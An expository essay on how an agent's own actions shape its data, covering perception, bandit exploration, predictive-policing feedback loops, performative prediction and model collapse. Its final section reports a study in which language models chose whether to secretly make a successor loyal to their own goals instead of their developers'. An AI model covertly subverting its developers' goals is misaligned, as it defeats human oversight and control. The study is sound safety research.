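Hoffmann adds that the signal can't literally be a copy of the command. A command to move the eye controls at least three pairs of muscles, whereas the resulting sensation is a shift in the pattern of light on the retina. To cancel this shift, the nervous system must predict what the command will do to the image. This prediction resembles an auxiliary assumption in a scientific test, because an error in it makes the effect of a movement look like a change in the world. For example, some people with polyneuritis, a nerve disease, get weaker sensations from their muscles than normal. When they press a hand against a wall, they feel the wall give way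 slightly.

These predictions can be detailed. According to Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, the part of the brain that processes sound responds less when people speak than when they hear a recording of the same speech. The response is stronger if experimenters distort the voice that speakers hear as they talk, so the brain seems to predict how the voice will sound as well as when it will occur. Speaking reduces the response less in people with schizophrenia, which may help explain why some of them attribute sensations they produced themselves to someone else.

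Sensations that an animal causes itself can also be useful. Fukutomi and Carlson describe African fish that find nearby objects by producing short electric pulses and sensing how the objects distort them. The same pulses interfere when the fish tries to detect another fish's signals. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* therefore treats the effects of an animal's own actions as a central part of perception, not just a disturbance to remove.

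### The kitten experiment

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need to move under their own power to learn to use their eyes. They raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, while the other sat in a carrier that a mechanism moved whenever the first kitten moved. Both received nearly the same visual stimulation, but only the first produced it by walking.

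Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens avoided the drop, but the passive kittens didn't seem to distinguish between the two sides. Held and Hein concluded that kittens must see the effects of their own movements to learn to guide their behaviour by sight.

In 1970, Hein and his colleagues tested whether the passive kittens had failed because they were frightened or generally reluctant to move. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it was carried. The kittens later avoided the cliff when using the first eye but not when using the second. Fear or a general reluctance to move would have affected performance with both eyes.

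But a kitten might also pay less attention while something else is moving it. In 1988, Richard Walk and his colleagues gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could distinguish the two sides of the cliff without having walked around, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them could not. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule this out, because the kittens may have paid less attention whenever they used the second eye.

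Experiments on people gave similarly mixed results. Held and his colleagues asked people to wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those in wheelchairs did not, even when they moved the chairs themselves. Several other researchers found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all, for example by noticing that their hand looked as if it was in one place and felt as if it was in another. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that moving helps people adapt but isn't necessary. This seems the most reasonable conclusion about the kittens too. Walking gave them useful information and a reason to pay attention to it, but they could sometimes get both in other ways.

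### Is seeing a kind of skill?

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë made the stronger claim that perceiving consists in using practical knowledge of how sensations would change if one moved. They called these patterns of change sensorimotor contingencies.

For example, a round plate on a table produces an elliptical image unless you look at it from directly above. From far enough away, the image is about half as high as it is wide when viewed from 30 degrees above the table, and 87 per cent as high at 60 degrees. O'Regan and Noë thought that seeing the plate as round involves knowing in practice how its image would change as you moved, even if you couldn't describe the change. They also thought the senses feel different because your movements affect the input to each sense differently. Closing your eyes, for instance, blocks your view of a plate but doesn't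 silence a radio.

A robot's movement can provide information that a single image lacks. For example, a robot can judge the size of an object without a picture by driving around it and measuring how quickly the robot has to turn. At 10 centimetres per second, the robot turns by about 115 degrees per second on a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, and half as fast on a circle twice as wide.

There is also evidence that people's own movements affect how they see depth. The same changing image can come from a stationary object seen by a moving person or from a moving object with its near and far parts reversed. In 2003 Mark Wexler found that people saw ambiguous displays of this kind differently when they moved their own heads than when an experimenter moved them, although the images on their retinas changed in the same way. So the command to move can affect what people see.

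One objection to O'Regan and Noë is that people who are almost completely paralysed can still see. O'Regan and Noë can answer that perceiving requires only knowing how sensations would change if one moved. But this answer makes it harder to use the kitten experiment as evidence, because the experiment concerned how animals acquire a skill rather than what seeing is. The philosopher Ned Block argued that O'Regan and Noë confuse the causes of an experience with the experience itself. This would be like counting the lessons a pianist needed as part of the performance.

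The patient D.F. presents another difficulty for the claim that perceiving is itself a skill. After carbon monoxide damaged her brain, she couldn't report the angle of a slot, but when the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card correctly. She seems to have had the practical skill without seeing the angle. O'Regan and Noë reply that people are aware of what they see only when they can also use their sensorimotor knowledge in thinking and planning. This may be true, but then the skill alone is not enough. Their account explains well how movement helps people perceive, but it remains doubtful that perceiving is simply a skill.

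### Actions and probabilities

We can describe the relation between action and observation without deciding what perception is. At time *t*, the world is in a state *s*ₜ, which produces an observation *o*ₜ. A policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed so far, selects an action *a*ₜ. The action affects the next state, which produces another observation. In symbols,

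*o*ₜ is drawn from P(*o* | *s*ₜ),

*a*ₜ is drawn from π(*a* | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

*s*ₜ₊₁ is drawn from P(*s* | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Because the action affects the next state, the same world can produce different observations under different policies. The lamp with two switches, for example, might light whenever at least one switch is up, or only when exactly one is. An agent that repeatedly flips a switch chosen at random will spend a quarter of its time in each combination of switches, so it will see the lamp on 75 per cent of the time with the first wiring and 50 per cent with the second. If the agent leaves the right switch down and flips only the left one, it will see the lamp on half the time with either wiring, and the likelihood ratio will stay at 1 however long it continues.

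But choosing which evidence to collect does not in itself bias the evidence. The probability of a sequence of actions and observations is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that the agent chose those actions, given what it had already observed, and the second depends on the world. The first factor is the same for both kinds of wiring, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. An agent can therefore look wherever it likes and still draw fair conclusions, as long as it takes its own actions into account.

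Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who failed to allow for their own actions. The scientist catches sea creatures in a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that none are less than two inches long. Suppose half of them are. If the net could catch creatures of every size, a catch of 20 would have less than a one in a million chance of containing no small ones. With the actual net, it is certain to contain none, so the catch seems like overwhelming evidence only if the scientist forgets about the mesh. The fish with the rotated eye also failed to allow correctly for its own action, because its nervous system wrongly predicted the effect of turning.

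### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed the theory of active inference, which extends the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. If a prediction fails, an animal can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. On this theory, when someone raises an arm, their brain first predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm until those sensations occur.

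William James had proposed a similar idea in 1890. Hoffmann describes a supporting experiment in which people pressed a key softly or hard and then heard a tone. They responded faster when a hard press produced a loud tone and a soft press a quiet one than when the pairing was reversed. The tone came only after the key press, so the difference must have come from expecting it. This shows that people anticipate the effects of their actions, though not that all action works by fulfilling predictions.

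Active inference also says how agents choose between policies. In one common version, the agent prefers the policy with the lowest value of

*G* = −(expected information gain) − E[log₂ P(*o*)],

where P(*o*) is how strongly the agent expects to make observation *o*, and E means the average over the observations that the policy might lead to. The first term favours actions that reduce uncertainty. For example, a rat that doesn't know which of two corridors contains food can gain one bit of information by looking at a reliable sign. The second term favours actions that lead to observations the agent expects to make, such as finding food.

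Critics objected that an animal that wants to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that what surprises an animal depends on what kind of animal it is. Suppose an animal expects to eat on 90 per cent of days. Its surprise, −log₂ P(*o*), is 0.15 bits on a day when it eats and 3.3 bits on a day when it doesn't. If the dark room has no food, the animal's surprise will be 3.3 bits every day it stays there. If it goes out and finds food four days out of five, its average surprise is only 0.8 bits, so by this measure it should leave.

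This answers the objection, but only because "expects" no longer has its ordinary meaning. An animal that had gone hungry for a month would have good evidence that it usually goes hungry. If it revised its expectation to match, staying in the room would no longer surprise it. The expectation keeps the animal looking for food only if it stays fixed despite this evidence, so it works more like a goal than a belief. The information term gives the animal another reason to leave, but only while it still has something to learn outside.

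Explaining behaviour as minimizing surprise also risks circularity, because almost any behaviour will minimize surprise if we are free to choose what the animal expects. Someone who infers from an animal's foraging that it expects to eat, and then cites this expectation to explain the foraging, has not tested the theory. To test it, they would have to estimate the expectation from other evidence and use it to predict something new.

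### Are actions like theories?

People interpret data in light of their theories, but their actions affect which data exist. A mistaken interpretation can be easier to correct than a missing observation. Two chemists who disagree about phlogiston can go back to the height of the water in the tube, as Norton recommends, and interpret it again. An astronomer who never pointed a telescope at part of the sky has no earlier record to reinterpret. The astronomer can only look now, which may be too late if the event is over.

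A false assumption about an instrument can make scientists miscalculate how likely a reading would be under each theory, and so get the wrong likelihood ratio. A poor choice of where to look usually leaves them with a correct ratio that is close to 1, so they learn little. But they need not reach a false conclusion unless, like the scientist with the net, they overlook the effect of their own choice.

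In practice, theories and actions are hard to separate because scientists use theories to decide what to record, as physicists did in the original design of the Fermilab experiment. A theory can then escape refutation even if it doesn't affect how anyone interprets the results, because nobody collects the data that would count against it.

Acting can also help people test an assumption. Looking longer at Hanson's cube won't show which edge is closer, because the cube is a drawing. With a real wire cube, people can move their heads to the side. If they move 10 centimetres, an edge one metre away shifts by 5.7 degrees and an edge 10 centimetres behind it shifts by 5.2 degrees. The edge that shifts more is closer, provided the cube is standing still. If they doubt that it is, they can touch it.

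### What inference cannot reveal

Some differences remain hidden from a perceiver however carefully it thinks. In *Wide Learning*, Chen (2026) states that if every experiment a learner can carry out has exactly the same probabilities for each result in two possible worlds, no way of processing the results can tell the learner which world it is in. This is because any calculation, even one that uses random numbers, turns identical probabilities into identical probabilities. The learner may have had some other reason to favour one world, but the results give it no reason to change its mind.

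Learning to carry out a new experiment can overcome this limit, but more computing power can't. Chen shows this with pairs of simulated worlds that share a public description of ten binary digits and differ only in one hidden digit. A probe reveals the hidden digit if the learner gives it the correct ten-digit address, which depends on the description. The learner can try only one of the 1,024 possible addresses, so an untrained learner almost never gets the probe to work and guesses the hidden digit wrong about half the time.

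During training, the learner is given 16 descriptions with their correct addresses, but no information about the hidden digits. It learns to calculate an address from a description. For new descriptions, it always finds the right address and makes no errors about the hidden digit. It has the same five basic operations as before, but it can now use them to get the evidence it needs.

The two worlds were not strictly indistinguishable before training, since a lucky guess would have revealed the difference. Chen counts an experiment as within a learner's reach only if the learner can carry it out at least 95 per cent of the time. This is a sensible practical standard, but the mathematical limit applies only when the results would be exactly the same. The simulation also has no noise, and Chen gave the learner the right general form for the rule connecting descriptions with addresses. Many other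 rules would fit the same 16 examples but give different addresses for new descriptions. So the simulation shows that learning can extend what a perceiver can observe, but not how often this happens outside such simple settings.

The learner also has to rely on a theory, in a broad sense, to find the evidence. That is fairly safe here because one of the five operations checks whether an address is valid without revealing the hidden digit, so the learner would find out if it had worked out the wrong rule. Joseph Weber had no comparable way to check whether his aluminium cylinders could detect gravitational waves.

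## What happens when a learning machine helps to produce its own data?

A program that selects job applicants gets no evidence about how well the people it rejected would have done the job. If its makers retrain it on the records of the people it selected, it becomes part of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. Even if a learner takes its own actions into account, it still lacks the evidence it has stopped collecting, and many learning machines keep no record of how their outputs affected their data.

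### Giving up on the better option

The simplest case is a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. In an example from *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), option A always pays half a point. Option B pays one point 75% of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. The learner tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far. A quarter of the time, B pays nothing on its first trial. When that happens, the learner takes A, gets half a point as expected, and never tries B again.

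B can also lose its lead later. Suppose the learner prefers B when the averages are equal. It will then abandon B as soon as B has failed more often than it has paid. If *p* is the chance that this ever happens, then

*p* = ¼ + ¾*p*²,

because B either fails at once or pays first and then has to fall behind by two steps instead of one. The solution that applies here is *p* = ⅓. A learner stuck with A for 1,000 rounds earns about 250 points less than it would have earned from B.

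Trying each option ten times at the start reduces the risk to about 5 per cent but does not remove it. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise in which students prove a general result of this kind.

Later payoffs can't correct the learner's mistake, because they all come from A, and its estimate of A is already correct. Suppose the two possibilities are that B pays three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. A single failure is three times as likely if B pays one quarter of the time, and the likelihood ratio will still be 3 to 1 after another million rounds of A. The learner's own records can show at most that it has tried B only once. If they also included what B would have paid in each round, the later results would soon outweigh the first failure.

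A learner that makes assumptions about how the options are related can get stuck in a similar way. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes how a few misleading early results can lead such a learner to a false model of the payoffs, in which an inferior option looks best. The model correctly predicts that option's payoff, so the learner keeps choosing it and its predictions keep coming true.

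### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that doesn't currently look best. The simplest method is to choose at random in, say, 10 per cent of rounds. With two options, the learner will then try the neglected one about once every 20 rounds, and will eventually find out that B is better. After that, it will still take A once every 20 rounds, losing about 12.5 points per 1,000 rounds. This is still much better than a one in three chance of losing 250.

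A more efficient method adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average and chooses the option with the highest total. The margin is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the learner has tried the option, so it is a tenth as large after 100 trials as after one. Each time the learner takes A, A's margin shrinks, and B's total soon exceeds A's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss after *T* rounds is guaranteed to be at most *T*²ᐟ³ for random exploration at a well-chosen rate and √*T* for this method. For a million rounds, these limits are 10,000 and 1,000.

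Exploration is sometimes unnecessary, which matters when the options are medical treatments, because exploring then means giving some patients the treatment that looks worse on the evidence so far. According to *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a learner that never explores can do nearly as well as possible when there are very many options, presumably because some of the good ones are likely to do well in their first trials.

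### Patrols and crime records

Some police forces have used software to predict where crimes will happen and sent patrols there. PredPol, a well-known program, uses a model of earthquake aftershocks. The model gives each area a constant background rate of crime, then raises the rate after each recorded crime by an amount that fades with time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation of why the model works better for earthquakes. Seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas the police find some crimes only where they patrol.

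In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied the consequences using drug crime in Oakland, California, as an example. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use seemed to be about equally common everywhere. But in 2010 the police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

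So far this shows only that a program trained on unrepresentative records makes unrepresentative predictions. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that the police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and added these crimes to its data. The program then predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in the areas it had already targeted.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation, notes that the study did not use predictions from any police force that had the software. PredPol was also not used for drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights group HRDAG, Lum replies that they chose drug crime because they could compare the records with the survey. Lum adds that the loop would make even representative records unrepresentative. This is true if patrols find extra crime, but the figure of 20 per cent was assumed, not measured.

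PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the software made things worse, but it doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, since the analysts may have relied on the same records as the software.

### The urn model

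*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one police officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood it stands for. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

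Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. A's long-run share of the patrols is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent, so there is a one in five chance that one neighbourhood or the other ends up with more than 90 per cent. If the urn starts with two red balls for every black one, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more, A's long-run share will be two thirds on average. Nothing corrects the original imbalance, because the officer finds crime in proportion to the patrols.

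If the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B will eventually get all the patrols. At every stage, the odds that the next ball added is black are 1.1 times the odds of drawing a black ball from the urn, so the share of black balls tends to keep rising. But this can take an extremely long time, because the ratio of black to red balls grows roughly as the eleventh root of the number of black balls. Starting from one ball of each colour, the police would typically have to record about 30 billion crimes before B got nine patrols out of ten. For neighbourhoods this similar, an imbalance in the original records is a much bigger problem than the runaway feedback.

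Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the crime rates differ more and the program discards old crimes, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. One area had 56.7 per cent of their combined estimated drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting essentially all the patrols.

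Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. If reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, the model without forgetting gives that area about 60 per cent of the patrols, close to the correct share. The allocation would be less accurate if residents of one area were less willing to call the police.

### Correcting for the patrols

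Ensign and colleagues proposed correcting the data by discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and officers find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to either. They will record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the police discard 90 per cent of the discoveries in A and 10 per cent in B, 9 are left in each. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

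In simulations with this correction, the urn settled on the right shares, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them. But if the police stop visiting B altogether, they make no discoveries there for the correction to keep. The correction also assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both places. If officers search more people in A, they will find more crime per visit there, and the correction will treat this as a real difference in crime.

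Whether anyone can detect the error therefore depends on what the police record. Someone who sees only the crime counts will find that they agree with the predictions, because the patrols helped to produce both. With the patrol records as well, they can calculate that officers record no more crime per visit in A than in B. They would still need outside evidence, like the health survey, to find out that officers search harder in A.

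Later work suggests that real cities are less predictable than the urn. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems in Baltimore and found that racial bias grew in most scenarios but could subside for a time before growing again. PredPol was generally the fairest and most accurate, though its bias also tended to grow faster. In a Pittsburgh field trial described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), researchers tried to weaken the loop by leaving out arrests and drug offences. They instead used emergency calls and reports of selected crimes, which they thought were less biased but not necessarily unbiased.

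### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank expects a customer to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

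Suppose the average outcome is *m* + *eθ* when the prediction is *θ*. For example, if 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default when the bank predicts no defaults, and each percentage point it predicts adds half a point to the default rate, then *m* = 10 and *e* = 0.5. If the bank predicts 10, then 15 per cent will default. If it retrains its model on this result, it will predict 15, and 17.5 per cent will default. With further retraining, it will predict 17.5, then 18.75, and so on towards 20.

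In general, a model that minimizes squared error will predict *m* + *eθ* after retraining. The prediction stops changing when *θ* = *m* + *eθ*, which gives

*θ* = *m*/(1 − *e*).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this value by *e*, so the predictions converge on it if *e* is between −1 and 1. If *e* is negative, they land alternately above and below it as they converge. With *e* = −0.5, a first prediction of 10 leads to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and eventually to about 6.67. If *e* is outside the range −1 to 1, the predictions don't settle unless they start at exactly the right value.

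Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties of a model. Let D(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results from using model *θ*. Model *θ* is performatively stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on D(*θ*). It is performatively optimal if no other model *θ′* would have a smaller average error on D(*θ′*) than *θ* has on D(*θ*). Checking for stability requires only the distribution for the model in use, whereas checking for optimality requires the distribution for every model.

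The bank's prediction of 20 per cent is stable. It is also optimal if the prediction affects only the average outcome and not how much outcomes vary around it. Yet by acting on its predictions, the bank has doubled the number of defaults. The model fits its data perfectly and is still a bad one for the bank and its customers, because neither stability nor optimality depends on whether the outcome is desirable.

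### Stable but inaccurate

A stable model can also be less accurate than the alternatives. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes an outcome whose average is fixed but which varies more when the prediction is higher. Suppose the average is always 10 and the standard deviation equals the prediction. Predicting 10 is stable, with an average squared error of 10² = 100. Predicting 5 is wrong by 5 on average but halves the standard deviation, so the average squared error is only 5² + 5² = 50. Retraining the model on the new data would change the prediction back to 10 and double the error.

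In an extreme case, every prediction fulfils itself. Suppose a school's forecast of each student's chance of passing an exam completely determines that chance. If the school forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, about half will pass, and no pattern in the results will count against the forecasts. But the forecasts do not explain why one student passed and another failed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still be as inaccurate as possible. Everyone would pass if the school forecast 100 per cent and fail if it forecast zero. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so the school could not use accuracy to choose the one that helps its students.

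Economists used to worry more about forecasts that defeat themselves. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. For example, drivers might avoid a road if the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50 per cent, and otherwise all use it and cause a jam. A model retrained every day would then alternate between forecasting a jam and forecasting none, and would always be wrong. Perdomo shows that a program can still learn forecasts that are right on average if it can choose them partly at random. It could forecast 49.9 per cent on half the days and 50.1 per cent on the rest, and there would be a jam on half the days, but these forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to drive on a given day.

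A stable model's own data can't show that another model would have been better, because that depends on what would have happened if people had used the other model, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains. But the bank could estimate this by comparing data from different predictions. When it predicted 10 per cent, the default rate was 15, and when it predicted 15, the rate was 17.5. Assuming nothing else had changed, each extra point in the prediction added half a point to the default rate. The bank could calculate *e* from these earlier results, but not from only the results it got after its predictions had settled at 20.

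Miller and colleagues recommend deliberately using varied models, estimating how the predictions affect the data, and using that estimate to choose the best model. This is a form of exploration and has similar drawbacks. Some borrowers would have to pay interest rates that the bank chose partly at random.

### Models trained on the output of models

Programs that generate text and images can change the data their successors are trained on, because people publish the output online, where developers collect training data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually deteriorate.

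A program that only counts words shows how this can happen. Suppose one word in a thousand is "sudra", and the program learns from a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain "sudra". If it doesn't, the program will never produce the word, and neither will any program that learns only from its output. Real language models give some probability to words they haven't seen, so they lose rare material more gradually.

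*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar process with numbers, in which each model in a chain fits a bell curve to data from the previous one. The spread eventually shrinks to zero, so the last models produce the same value every time. If each model learns from 100 values and estimates the variance as the average squared distance from their mean, the variance falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation, leaving about 37 per cent after 100 generations. A standard adjustment corrects this bias, but the variance still shrinks in the long run because random rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel out. For example, a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) confirms that biased estimates speed up collapse.

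A model trained only on its predecessor's output can't detect any of this, because a missing word looks the same as a word that never existed, and the narrower curve fits the narrower data. Someone who had kept the original data could see the difference immediately.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In these examples, each generation's data replace the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse if developers kept the original data and added the generated data to them.

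We can see why by following an estimate of an average. Suppose the first model estimates it from 100 real measurements, and each later model produces 100 new values centred on its predecessor's estimate. If the new values replace the old ones, every generation adds an equal and independent error, so after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was at first. If developers keep everything, the new values are only half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. The expected squared error is then

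1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65 however many generations there are.

So keeping the data stops the error from growing without limit, but the final model is still worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism of accumulating generated data and proposes giving real and generated data different weights.

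Researchers still disagreed about this in 2025. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites some who showed that the error levels off when data accumulate, others who found that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and still others who argued that accumulation only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable without real data, and that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it.

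Part of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The example of the average counts if the word means any lasting loss compared with training on real data, but not if it means that errors grow without limit. There is more agreement that a regular supply of new real data helps, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* reports that it prevents collapse. But developers often can't tell which text online came from a person, so an archive from before language models became common is valuable, although it can't contain anything people have written since.

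### Writing about AI

Language models also learn from what people write about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn against their makers and research papers that warn about deception. If a model learns from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, predictions of bad behaviour could help cause it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario,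 the model had to design its successor, and could either give it the goals its developers had specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like those in the invented documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
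| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the invented documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, in the same way, to follow instructions and respond safely. The model that had seen the good examples still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had seen the bad examples now chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text, reversing the original effect.

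This is good evidence that writing about AI affects how models answer questions like these, but much weaker evidence that warnings about AI make finished models dangerous. The models were small by current standards, and choosing between two written answers is different from acting over a long period. The experiment also covered only half of the loop. To complete the loop, people would have to write about how these models behaved, and developers would have to train new models on that writing.

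If writing about machines influenced how models behave, that writing would tend to look accurate. A model trained on stories about deceptive machines might deceive someone, and people would reasonably report that machines deceive. Nobody could tell from the model's training text and behaviour alone whether the stories had predicted the deception or helped to cause it. Tice and colleagues could tell because they trained otherwise similar models on different text.
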